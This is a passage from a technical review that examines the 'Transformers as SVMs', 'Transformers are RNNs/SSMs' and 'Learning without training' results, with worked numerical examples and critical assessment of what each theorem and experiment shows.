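Take a single sequence with the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query (1, 0), the head $v = (1, 0)$ and the label 1. The token scores are 1 and 0, so (1, 0) is optimal. The query picks out the first column of $W$, and the constraint becomes $W_{11} - W_{21} \ge 1$. The smallest matrix that satisfies it is

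$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0\\ -1/2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The attention scores are then 1/2 and −1/2. Multiplying the matrix by a constant leaves its direction unchanged but moves attention to the optimal token:

| Multiple of the Att-SVM solution | Difference in attention scores | Attention on the optimal token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Many other matrices have the same effect on this sequence. For example, scaling up a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere also sends the attention on (1, 0) to 1. But the two matrices can give different results on a new sequence, such as one containing (1, 0) and (1, 1). The Att-SVM solution scores these tokens 1/2 and 0, so (1, 0) still gets more attention. The other matrix gives both a score of 1, so it splits the attention equally however much it is scaled up. Many directions would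 select the right token in the original sequence, and the theorem's contribution is to identify the one that training takes.

Ordinary gradient descent also moves slowly here. The gradient shrinks along with the attention left on the other token, so the difference in scores grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching a difference of 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5.

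### What the proofs cover

The most general of these results concerns the regularization path rather than a training algorithm. The path traces the weights that minimize the loss within a norm limit $R$ as $R$ grows. It is a common stand-in for gradient descent because longer training also produces larger weights. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that the path for $W$ converges in direction to the Att-SVM solution, provided that each sequence has a unique optimal token and the constraints can be satisfied.

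Gradient descent may settle on a token that isn't the best in its sequence but has a higher score than its neighbors. A token's neighbors are those whose attention scores are exactly 1 lower than its own in the SVM solution that selects it. Such a choice defines a locally optimal direction, and training converges to that direction if it starts close enough to it with large enough weights. The discussion section describes the implicit bias as "independent of the initialization process", but this can only be right when a single direction is available. Otherwise the starting point determines which SVM problem the layer solves.

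The theorem guarantees convergence to the globally optimal solution if gradient descent starts from zero and its first step already favors every optimal token. That first step must be very large, and all later steps must keep the optimal tokens ahead by a fixed fraction of the norm. The earlier paper guaranteed global convergence of gradient descent only for a single training sequence whose non-optimal tokens all had equal scores. According to Sheen and colleagues, who worked on the same problem, *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (2024) later proved global convergence, with a rate, under certain assumptions about the data.

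The result also assumes that the layer is trained with a single matrix $W$. Real transformers train the key and query matrices separately, which doesn't change what the layer can compute but does change which solution training moves toward. With separate matrices, the regularization path minimizes the nuclear norm of $KQ^{\top}$, the sum of its singular values, instead of the Frobenius norm. Minimizing the nuclear norm favors matrices of low rank. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of 1.41 and a nuclear norm of 2, while a matrix with 0.9 in all four places has rank one and both norms equal to 1.8. The rank-one matrix therefore has the smaller nuclear norm, even though its Frobenius norm is larger. In the example with two tokens, minimizing either norm happens to give the same solution.

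| | Combined matrix $W$ | Separate $K$ and $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Norm in the SVM problem | Frobenius | Nuclear |
| Regularization path | Proved | Proved |
| Gradient descent to a local solution | Proved for suitable starts | Experiments |
| Gradient descent to the global solution | Proved under conditions on the first and later steps; experiments otherwise | Experiments |

Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, filled part of the gap for separate matrices. They confirmed the nuclear-norm prediction for gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, when both matrices are diagonal. They assume that all non-optimal tokens in a sequence have the same score, that the initial loss is low and that the weights have a limiting direction. For matrices that aren't diagonal, they add much stronger conditions. The optimal tokens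 of different sequences must be perpendicular, as must the queries, and each query must be parallel to its optimal token. A space with $d$ dimensions can have only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the training set can contain at most $d$ sequences.

Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that the Att-SVM constraints have a solution for almost all datasets if the vector length $d$ is at least the number of training sequences and at least $T-1$. The original transformer's vectors have 512 numbers, so the guarantee would cover at most 512 training sequences. The constraints may still have a solution for a larger dataset, since the condition is not necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one for a corpus of text.

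The remaining conditions are a single layer with one attention head and, for most of the theory, a linear prediction head. Tarzanagh and colleagues keep the prediction head fixed so that it can't reach zero loss by itself and leave attention nothing to learn. The task is binary classification, and the main theorems use a single query per sequence. An appendix extends the regularization-path results to a label at every position. The mask that hides later tokens fits into the same framework.

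### What kind of support vector machine it is

A trained layer of this sort still computes a softmax average and applies $v$, so it doesn't classify the way an SVM does. The SVM problem describes only the direction that $W$ takes during training. If the label in the two-token example is changed to −1 and the head stays the same, the token scores become −1 and 0, and training moves attention toward (0, 1), which is now the optimal token. The output falls toward 0 but never becomes negative, so the layer still predicts 1 and misclassifies its only training sequence, even though in the limit it separates the tokens with the largest possible margin.

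An ordinary SVM does appear in the token-selection paper, where Tarzanagh and colleagues also consider training the head. With logistic loss and further conditions on the data, the best head approaches an SVM that separates the selected tokens by label as the norm limit grows. This result again concerns the regularization path, and the paper lists gradient descent on the head and attention together as an open problem. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* keeps the head fixed, so the "as" in its title needs a good deal of qualification. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) describes the result more exactly as an equivalence between training one self-attention layer and an SVM problem, with global convergence under certain assumptions.

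The theorem also doesn't imply that a model attends to one token when its training ends. At the first scale in the table, 27 percent of the attention is still on the wrong token, although the weights point exactly in the SVM direction. Developers also often train language models with weight decay, which can keep the norm of the weights finite. Soudry and colleagues note that, for linear classifiers, any fixed amount of such regularization generally gives a solution that isn't the max-margin one. I expect the same of attention, though the theorems don't address it.

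### The experiments

Tarzanagh and colleagues tested the theory mostly on small random problems. In one set of experiments, they ran gradient descent on 500 random datasets for each vector size, using five sequences of five tokens. As the vectors got larger, the share of runs that reached the globally optimal direction approached 100 percent, whether they trained one combined matrix or separate ones. The researchers conjecture that larger vectors leave no other direction for the weights to converge to. When the globally optimal tokens were hard to separate, the runs tended toward local solutions with larger margins.

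In the token-selection paper, Tarzanagh and colleagues tested a real architecture by training a vision transformer from scratch for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled images. They measured how widely the classification token spread its attention over 256 image patches, using $1/\sum_t a_t^2$, which is 256 when attention is perfectly even and 1 when a single patch gets all of it. Over training, the attention became more concentrated and the norm of the last layer's key-query matrix grew.

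The experiment tracked the norm of the weights and the concentration of the softmax, but not the direction in which the weights grew. The results agree with the theory but are weak evidence for it, because scaling up almost any set of unequal attention scores concentrates the softmax. The same trend would appear if the weights were growing in a direction unrelated to an SVM.

### Nonlinear heads and stacked layers

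In a transformer, a feed-forward network follows the attention, which makes the prediction head nonlinear, so the best attention pattern may be a mixture of tokens. In the two-token example, subtracting the squared length of the average token from the output makes the head $v\cdot x - \lVert x\rVert^2$. With a share $a$ of the attention on the first token, the output is $a - a^2 - (1-a)^2$, which is highest at $a = 0.75$. The layer reaches this share exactly at finite weights, about 1.1 times the Att-SVM solution. The weights therefore need not grow forever, and there is no limiting direction to describe.

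Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that heads of this type can make it optimal to attend to several tokens. For cases where the layer keeps some tokens and suppresses the rest, they propose that the weights behave like

$$W \approx W_{\text{fin}} + C\,W_{\text{mm}}$$

with $C$ growing during training. The finite part $W_{\text{fin}}$ sets the proportions among the selected tokens. The other part solves a modified SVM problem, in which all selected tokens have equal attention scores and beat every suppressed token by at least 1. This formula is a proposal, supported by experiments and not by a general proof.

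In the experiments, the head was a small network with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each trial used three sequences of four tokens, with each token a vector of 4 to 10 numbers, and there were 500 random trials for each vector length. For the longer vectors, the correlation between the trained weights and the formula averaged more than 0.99. In another experiment, with one sequence of ten tokens and a penalty like the one above, the correlation stayed above 0.95 but fell as the layer selected more tokens.

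These correlations are high, but the formula uses results from the trained layer, so it isn't a forecast made before training. Tarzanagh and colleagues identified which tokens the trained layer had selected, computed the finite part from its attention, and chose the mixture of the two parts that best fitted the trained weights. In the ReLU experiment, they also excluded runs in which any token received between one millionth and one thousandth of the attention, because such tokens were neither clearly selected nor clearly suppressed. They acknowledge the filtering and the imperfect correlations as limitations.

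The abstract ends with the hope that the findings will inspire a view of multilayer transformers as "a hierarchy of SVMs". No theorem in the paper covers this, and the conclusion lists multiple heads and layers among the open problems. One difficulty is that the theorems treat the tokens as fixed. In a deep network, an upper layer's tokens are the outputs of lower layers that are also being trained, so the constraints of the upper layer's SVM problem would change throughout training.

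### Next-token prediction

*Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) brought the theory closer to language modeling by replacing the two labels with the next token in a sequence. The paper describes the training data with graphs, one for each possible last token. Whenever a sequence ending in that token continues with token $y$, the graph gets an arrow from $y$ to every other token in the sequence. One token has higher priority than another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second but not back, and the two tie if paths lead both ways.

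Suppose the training data consist of the sequence "red blue and" twice, followed once by "red" and once by "blue". Arrows run in both directions between "red" and "blue", and from each of them to "and", so the two colors tie and both outrank "and". As training continues, attention to "and" approaches zero, while "red" and "blue" each approach one half, so the layer never concentrates on a single token. Natural text often allows several continuations, so ties like this may well be common.

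Li and colleagues prove that the weights again split into a growing SVM part, which suppresses lower-priority tokens, and a finite part, which divides attention among tokens of equal priority. This confirms, for one setting, the kind of decomposition Tarzanagh and colleagues proposed for nonlinear heads. With the usual log loss, the training problem is also convex, so gradient descent converges from any starting point. On 100 random datasets with a vocabulary of six tokens, the average correlation with the SVM direction was about 0.987 after 4,000 steps, an angle of about 9 degrees. These runs used normalized gradient descent, which keeps the step length constant and so avoids the slowdown of ordinary gradient descent.

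The convexity depends on strong assumptions. The fixed head must respond only to the embedding of the correct token, which requires the vocabulary to be no larger than the number of entries in each embedding. The original transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and embeddings with 512 entries. The correct next token must also appear in the input. With such a head, a sequence followed by a new token contributes nothing to the gradient, so the layer learns only to choose among tokens already present. When Li and colleagues tried a squared loss or a less restricted head, gradient descent tended to find local solutions again.

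The bias toward large margins can also arise without attention, or without an exponential in the loss. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) derives a related SVM problem for next-token prediction with a linear model. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a max-margin result for a minimal attention model that finds a matching token earlier in the sequence and copies from it. That model trains with squared error, which has no exponential tail, so the bias has to come from the exponential in the softmax. The proof relies on explicit technical assumptions. The norm of the weights grows only with the logarithm of training time, so doubling the norm means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

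## "Transformers are RNNs" and "Transformers are SSMs": identities for attention without softmax

The support vector machine theorem describes a direction that weights approach during training. The claim that transformers are recurrent networks has a firmer basis because it relies on an exact identity. But that identity is for attention with a feature map in place of the softmax, and standard transformers use the softmax.

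### Attention as a running sum

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one token at a time. It keeps a state, a set of numbers that summarizes the tokens so far, and combines it with each new token to produce an output and an updated state. It can't go back to earlier tokens. Causal attention, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, seems to require going back, because it compares each new query with all the earlier keys.

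With a feature map $\phi$, the comparison isn't necessary. The regrouped formula for linear attention contains two sums over the tokens, and under a causal mask both stop at the current position $i$. Each sum therefore differs from its previous value by a single term, and Katharopoulos and colleagues update them one token at a time, starting from zero:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + \phi(k_i), \qquad \text{output}_i = \frac{S_i\,\phi(q_i)}{z_i\cdot\phi(q_i)}$$

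The matrix $S_i$ and the vector $z_i$ are the state. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, so the whole layer is an RNN.

Suppose the keys are 1, 2 and 1, the values are 4, 2 and 6, the third query is 3, and $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. Attention gives the three tokens weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the output is 3.5. In the recurrent version, $S$ goes from 4 to 8 to 14 and $z$ from 1 to 3 to 4, so the output is $(14 \cdot 3)/(4 \cdot 3)$, which is also 3.5.

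The attention form is useful during training, when the whole sequence is available and it can process all positions in parallel. During generation the recurrent form is much more efficient, because each new token takes the same time and memory however long the text already is. If keys, values and features all have 64 entries, $S$ holds 4,096 numbers and $z$ holds 64, whatever the length. Softmax attention stores a key and a value for every token, so it needs less memory only for sequences of up to 32 tokens. After 10,000 tokens it stores 1,280,000 numbers.

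### Fast weights and a full memory

The recurrence is older than the transformer. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber designed networks in which a "slow" network learns to change the weights of a second, "fast" network while reading a sequence. One kind of change adds the outer product of two vectors to the fast weights, as the update above adds $v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$ to $S$. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) derive this equivalence, which is exact apart from normalization, and their title, *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, is limited to linear transformers. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues with showing the equivalence for unnormalized attention in 2016.

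Viewed as a memory, $S$ has limited capacity. If it stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1), without normalization, a query equal to either key returns the right value because the keys are perpendicular. If $S$ also stores 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) returns $5 + 0.6 \cdot 10 = 11$ instead of 5. A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some interference is unavoidable once $S$ stores more than $d$ pairs.

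Schlag and colleagues reduce the interference by looking up what the memory already returns for the new key, then storing a fraction of the difference between that and the new value. The model learns to set that fraction for each token. In the example, the memory already returns 8.6 for the third key. Adding the missing 1.4 makes it return 10 for that key and 5.84 instead of 11 for the first. This update, known as the delta rule, is a gradient step on the squared error between the stored value and the new one. It includes the subtraction that Dai and colleagues' equation lacks.

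### The softmax needs infinitely many features

An identity of this kind for softmax attention would need a feature map for which $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$ equals $e^{q \cdot k}$ for every query and key. Take 0, 1 and 2 as both the queries and the keys. The exponentials form the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & e & e^2\\ 1 & e^2 & e^4 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose determinant is about 51. With only two features, any three-by-three table of dot products has a determinant of zero, so two features can't produce this one. In the same way, $n$ different numbers require at least $n$ features, and no finite number is enough for all inputs.

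Katharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but when they present the recurrence, they write that it can represent any transformer, "in theory even the ones using softmax attention". This is true only if the state can hold infinitely many numbers, and nobody can run such a network.

A finite state can approximate the softmax. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) starts from the series $e^s = 1 + s + s^2/2 + \dots$. Cutting it off after a few terms gives a recurrent layer of fixed size. For keys with 64 entries, stopping at the squared term requires 2,145 features and a state of about 137,000 numbers. Adding the cubic term raises this to 47,905 features and about 3.1 million numbers, more than softmax attention stores for 10,000 tokens. Like the cruder $1+s$ in von Oswald's two-head experiment, the shorter series is accurate only for small scores $s$. *Taylor-Calibrate* uses the series only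 to choose starting values for a recurrent layer, and training then adjusts them.

In their experiments, Katharopoulos and colleagues trained new models using a simple positive function as the feature map, without trying to approximate the exponential. On images of handwritten digits, their linear model scored 0.644 bits per dimension and the softmax model 0.621 (lower is better), but the linear model generated images about 300 times faster. On small color photographs, the linear model scored slightly better after a week of training, 3.40 against 3.47, having made three times as many passes through the data. In speech recognition, it got 8.1 percent of speech sounds wrong and the softmax model 5.1 percent. The paper says the feature map performs on par with the full transformer, which fits the image results better than the speech result. All these results compare two different models rather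 than two ways of computing the same one.

### A state that grows

Softmax transformers are still recurrent in a weaker sense. When they generate text, they usually store the keys and values of all earlier tokens and add one of each at every step. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) treats this store as an RNN state that grows with every token. This identity is also exact, and it holds for softmax attention.

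It is also much less informative, because any model that reads from left to right is an RNN if its state can grow to include the entire input. The word "RNN" usually implies a state of fixed size, which makes recurrent models efficient to run but prone to forgetting.

Oren and colleagues tested how much of the growing state a language model needs by limiting it in pretrained models with about seven billion parameters, which normally kept 4,096 tokens. Once the state was full, they discarded the token with the lowest attention score at each step. With 512 tokens, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on full-length books stayed within 0.4 of the unrestricted model's. The models needed about half the tokens to get comparable results when answering questions about details in long documents. In a story-writing test with a larger model, GPT-4 preferred the unrestricted model's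 story to the limited one's 47 percent of the time when the limit was 256 tokens, and 6 percent of the time when it was 1,024.

The models can often work with a bounded state, but they lose some ability to retrieve details. They still apply ordinary softmax attention to the tokens they keep.

### State space models as masked attention

A state space model (SSM) is a recurrent network with a state that changes linearly in its input:

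$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

$A_t$ determines how the old state carries over, $B_t$ how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ how the output depends on the state. In Gu and Dao's 2023 Mamba architecture, all three can vary with the input, so the model can retain some tokens and ignore others.

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, connect these models to attention by writing out the recurrence. If $A_t$ multiplies the whole state by a single number $a_t$, the output is

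$$y_t = \sum_{s\le t} (a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1})\,(C_t\cdot B_s)\,x_s$$

This is linear attention without normalization, with $C_t$ as the query, $B_s$ as the key and $x_s$ as the value. The product in front, which Dao and Gu call a mask, reduces the influence of earlier tokens if the factors are less than 1. In the earlier example with keys 1, 2 and 1, suppose each step halves the state before adding the new term. The state goes from 4 to 6 to 9, and the query of 3 gives an output of 27. In the attention form, the scores are 3, 6 and 3, and the mask multiplies them by 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The weighted sum of the values is $3 + 6 + 18$, which is also 27.

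The two families overlap, but neither contains the other:

| Model | How the old state fades | Relation to attention |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Not at all | Equal to an SSM with every $a_t = 1$ |
| RetNet | At a constant rate | Equal to linear attention with a fixed decay |
| Core layer of Mamba-2 | At one rate per step, which depends on the input | Equal to linear attention with an input-dependent decay |
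| Original Mamba | At a separate rate for each entry of the state | No single mask; needs a wider definition of masked attention |
| Softmax attention | It keeps every key and value | No equivalent SSM with a finite state |

*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) gives a wider definition that lets each entry of the state have its own decay, and proves that, under some conditions, all three versions of Mamba are forms of masked linear attention. Dao and Gu also prove a partial converse. If a form of masked attention without softmax has a recurrence of bounded order, its mask must be semiseparable, which is a kind of low-rank structure. Some semiseparable masks don't correspond directly to a standard SSM, but an SSM with a larger state can represent them.

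These identities don't extend to softmax attention, for the same reason as before. An SSM with $N$ numbers in its state corresponds to a table of token-to-token weights in which every block on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$. In softmax attention, the rank of these blocks can exceed any fixed $N$ if the sequence is long enough.

Dao and Gu state this restriction clearly in the paper, though not in its title. In a footnote on the first page, they explain that the connections "only relate to certain flavors of attention" and that the title is an homage to *Transformers are RNNs*. They refer to "variants of attention" in the abstract, and emphasize in a later section that their model does not generalize standard softmax attention.

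Dao and Gu's experiments also give a reason to distinguish softmax transformers from state space models. At 2.7 billion parameters, Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 6.09 and a comparable transformer 6.13. A Mamba-2 model with softmax attention in six of its 64 layers did better than either, at 5.95. The pattern was similar in smaller models, where the best mixture had attention in about a tenth of the layers. If softmax layers and state space layers served the same purpose, mixing them shouldn't help. Dao and Gu suggest that the attention layers look up earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to compress everything into its state.

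### Copying a string

Copying tests this difference directly, because a model can't repeat a string that it hasn't kept. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, consider every model with a fixed number of possible states, including ordinary RNNs, Mamba and linear transformers. Once such a model has read a string, what it writes depends only on its state. A model with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states can therefore write at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ different copies. With $D$ symbols there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$, so on random strings the error rate is at least

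$$1 - \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}$$

With suitable weights, a two-layer softmax transformer can provably copy a string. It takes the last $n$ symbols it has written, finds where they occur in the original and writes the symbol that follows. This fails only if some sequence of $n$ symbols occurs twice. For 1,000 random letters, the chance of that is at most about 8 percent for $n = 5$ and 0.0005 percent for $n = 8$. The number of weights grows only slowly with the length of the string, but the store of keys and values grows with every token.

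The theorem for fixed states rules out little at ordinary lengths, since 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, as Jelassi and colleagues point out. The transformer result is also only a construction, so they trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. Because 300 random letters fit into 45 32-bit numbers, the difference must come mostly from how easily the models learn to copy, not from the size of the state.

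In another test, they trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than those in training. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, and one with the position encoding from the proof stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. That model started to fail when the string contained repeated sequences of five or more tokens, which suggests it had learned something close to the method in the proof.

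This does not necessarily conflict with the result of Katharopoulos and colleagues, whose linear transformer matched the softmax model on a copying task. Their sequences had at most 128 tokens and ten different symbols, and they compared how the training loss fell, not how the models handled longer strings.

A small change to a related task supports the memory explanation. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a string and then a short key from it, and asked for the tokens that followed the key. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the key came first, so that the model could look for it while reading the string, Mamba handled longer strings perfectly and did better than some of the transformers.

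The difference also appears in pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. Mamba generally predicted text slightly better at a given size. But the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at looking up a number in a phone book of at least 70 entries. The largest models of each type answered questions on short paragraphs about equally well, but Mamba got worse faster as the paragraphs got longer.

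These results refute either title if it is read as a general claim that softmax transformers and fixed-state models have the same abilities. They don't show that recurrent models are always worse at recall. On a synthetic test with many pairs to remember, Dao and Gu found that Mamba-2 did much better than the original Mamba and even better than softmax attention, and that a larger state consistently helped. Some tasks also favor recurrence. Jelassi and colleagues cite work in which an LSTM kept track of a single changing value on unfamiliar sequences while transformers failed to.

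### Converting pretrained models

The identity does not cover the softmax, so in practice converting a pretrained transformer into an RNN takes training rather than algebra alone. Researchers replace the attention layers and then use distillation, which trains the new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal values of the original (the teacher).

*Attention to Mamba* (2026) distills a Transformer into a Mamba model in two stages. The first trains a feature map so that linear attention approximates softmax attention. The second uses the algebraic correspondence between linear attention and SSMs to initialize a Mamba layer, then refines the result with more distillation. This identity applies only in the second stage, after linear attention has replaced softmax attention.

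The loss from the first stage depends heavily on the feature map. *Flexformer* (2026) reports tests on RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter text classifier. Feature maps that use random samples to estimate the softmax's exponential, correctly on average, severely reduced the model's performance. Learned feature maps recovered nearly all of the lost performance and did slightly better than softmax on one task. This suggests that the most faithful approximation isn't necessarily the best substitute in practice. But RoBERTa reads text in both directions, so the converted model isn't an RNN.

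Image models have been harder to convert. *The Kernel Reality Check* (2026) distilled three image classifiers with softmax accuracies between 79.8 and 82.9 percent. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.5 points with the Hedgehog and LARA methods and by 7.3 to 10.1 points with DiJiang. A modified version of LARA came within 1.3 points of the softmax accuracy. Larger models didn't lose less accuracy. The paper cautions against attributing the drops only to the limits of what linear attention can express, so better training might reduce them.

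How well converted large language models perform depends on the test. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier conversions often match their teachers on language understanding and knowledge but fall short when writing mathematics or code. Some common tests require little long-range memory. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025), a converted model with three billion parameters performed well on commonsense questions even though each layer could attend to only 16 recent tokens. That paper recommends keeping full softmax attention in the layers where it reduces the distillation error most, so part of the state still grows.

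Hauzenberger and colleagues avoid a growing state but don't remove the softmax entirely. Each of their layers combines a recurrent memory with softmax attention over a window of recent tokens and the first four tokens of the text, and all three parts were important. They converted Llama, Qwen and Olmo models into students of this kind. One student matched its teacher on language understanding and exceeded it on four generation tasks, but in other settings the students recovered only most of the teacher's performance. Since neither the recurrent memory nor the window grows, the students are RNNs in the strict sense. But these results compare benchmark scores, whereas an identity would require the student to give the same output as its teacher for every input.

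## "Learning without training": a prompt rewritten as a weight change

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact identity for a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network (MLP), with the softmax left in the attention. If you delete the prompt and change one weight matrix in the MLP by the right amount, the block gives the same output as before. The abstract suggests that this mechanism "may be the reason why" language models can learn in context.

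The equation is correct for almost any block, but the required weight change differs from one question to the next. The equation would also hold if the model had learned nothing from the prompt.

### Moving the change from the input to the weights

Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for a query on its own, and $a + \delta$ its output for the same query after a prompt. The MLP starts by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. To get the same result without the prompt, we need a change $\Delta W$ such that

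$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta)$$

This reduces to $\Delta W a = W\delta$, and one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

because $a^{\top}a$ cancels the denominator. The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as before, so its output is the same too. The only requirement is that $a$ isn't zero. The change is the outer product of two vectors, which makes it a matrix of rank one.

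Suppose every vector is a single number and the weight is 2. The prompt changes the attention output from 1 to 1.5 for one query and from 2 to 2.2 for another.

| | Output without the prompt | Output with the prompt | Result after multiplying by 2 | Weight that gives this result without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second query | 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The weight has to rise by 1 for the first query and by 0.2 for the second, although the prompt is the same. Using the first query's weight for the second gives an output of 6 instead of 4.4.

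A single new weight would work for both queries only if the prompt changed the attention output by the same factor for both, for instance from 2 to 3 in the second case. With longer vectors, one matrix can usually fit as many queries as the vectors have entries. Those queries then determine the matrix completely, so it will generally be wrong for the next query. The identity therefore doesn't produce an updated model that has learned the task. It also fails Shen and colleagues' test for equivalence, which requires one changed model to give the right output for every new input.

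Dai and colleagues' equation had one matrix for all queries, but only because they had removed the softmax. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, writing that their result suggests no fixed weight change can represent a prompt exactly in a general transformer block.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to what the paper calls a contextual block, which has two parts. The first is any layer that accepts a vector with or without a context, such as multi-head softmax attention or a recurrent network. The second is any neural network that begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. The theorem holds for any prompt and also covers deleting only part of it.

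In a standard block, the residual connection also carries the attention output past the MLP. Changing $W$ can't correct this second path, so Dherin and colleagues also add $\delta$, the prompt's effect on the attention output, to the MLP's final bias (a vector of constants). For the first query above, the residual path carries 1 instead of 1.5, and the bias adds the missing 0.5.

Many other changes to $W$ would work equally well, since any matrix that sends $a$ to zero can be added to $\Delta W$. In a later version, Dherin and colleagues prove that their formula gives the smallest change, measured by the Frobenius norm, among those that pass the same values to the rest of the MLP. The change also leaves $W$'s output the same for every vector perpendicular to $a$. If another query's attention output is perpendicular to the first one's, the first query's weight change therefore has no effect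 on that query, even if the prompt would have.

In the conclusion of the first version, Dherin and colleagues acknowledged that they were "still analyzing a toy model", because the theorem covered only one block, the output for the last input token and the first generated token. They also wrote in the abstract that the result held "under mild simplifying assumptions". A later abstract omits this phrase, which is partly justified because the later version extends the theorem to stacks of blocks, but the weight change still depends on the query.

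### The regression experiments

To check the theorem, Dherin and colleagues trained a one-layer softmax transformer on linear regression with two input variables and up to 100 examples per prompt. They compared its predictions with those of the same model given only the query and the changed weights. Over 100 new tasks, the predictions matched to about seven decimal places.

The agreement between the two losses confirms that the formula and the code are right. It is little evidence about learning, because the two sides of an identity can differ only through rounding or a mistake. The losses also agreed at every checkpoint during training, so the equation held equally well before the model could do the task.

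The paper then adds the examples to the prompt one at a time and writes each resulting weight change as a step of gradient descent. Suppose the first example moves the attention output from 1 to 1.3 and the second moves it to 1.5. If the weight starts at 2, the equivalent weight becomes 2.6 and then 3. The two "losses" are $-0.6W$ and $-0.4W$, with a learning rate of 1. Both are trace losses, which can turn any weight change into a gradient step, and neither contains labels.

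In the trained model, these steps got smaller as the prompt got longer, which Dherin and colleagues compare to gradient descent converging. But an untrained layer would show much the same pattern, because attention computes an average, and each new example tends to move an average less as examples accumulate. If all examples get equal weight, the 11th moves the average by 1/11 of the distance between the two, and the 100th by 1/100.

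The comparison with finetuning is more informative, because it could have failed. Dherin and colleagues finetuned the model on the same examples, one at a time and in the same order, changing only $W$. Averaged over 100 trials, finetuning and the equivalent weight change lowered the loss on the test query similarly, though not identically, and the two changes to $W$ pointed in similar directions. This is some evidence that prompting and finetuning resemble each other in a small model trained for regression. The evidence would be stronger with the same comparison on an untrained model, since that control undermined much of Dai and colleagues' evidence. The comparison also covers only one query at a time. Finetuning produces a matrix that can be used for any query, whereas the equivalent weight change has to be recalculated for each one.

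### Other positions and modern models

Soon after the result appeared, Francesco Innocenti, a researcher at Oxford, discussed it in a blog post, *In-Context Learning Demystified?* (2025). He praises the token-by-token gradient steps for matching the intuition that each addition to a long prompt should matter less. The limitations he mentions are that the theorem doesn't consider several blocks or more than one generated token.

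*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) removes some of these limits by extending the identity to every token position, to later blocks and to the usual arrangement of normalization and residual connections. Innocenti and Achour point out that the original treatment of residual connections omitted the block's own input from what the MLP receives. Their formula closely matched the predictions of a five-layer transformer trained on regression.

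"Learning without training" also extends the identity to other positions, which shows how little the identity requires of the prompt. The changed block still receives only the final query, but its output has to equal the original block's output at another position, which belongs to a different token. The weight change therefore has to make up for the difference between the two tokens as well as for the missing context. This is possible because the general formula works for any two inputs to the MLP, not just the same query with and without a prompt, provided that the one being replaced isn't zero.

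*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, which shares three authors with the original paper, deals with the designs used in current language models. Many of these have no bias to absorb the residual difference, so the proof changes an output matrix or a scaling vector instead. The paper also covers gated MLPs, which multiply two intermediate results, and mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their MLPs.

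| Restriction in the first version | Later work |
|---|---|
| One block | Removed by all three later proofs |
| Output at the last position only | Removed by Innocenti and Achour |
| Simplified residual connections and no normalization before the MLP | Removed by Innocenti and Achour |
| MLP with biases | Removed by *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates* |
| A separate weight change for each query | Remains |

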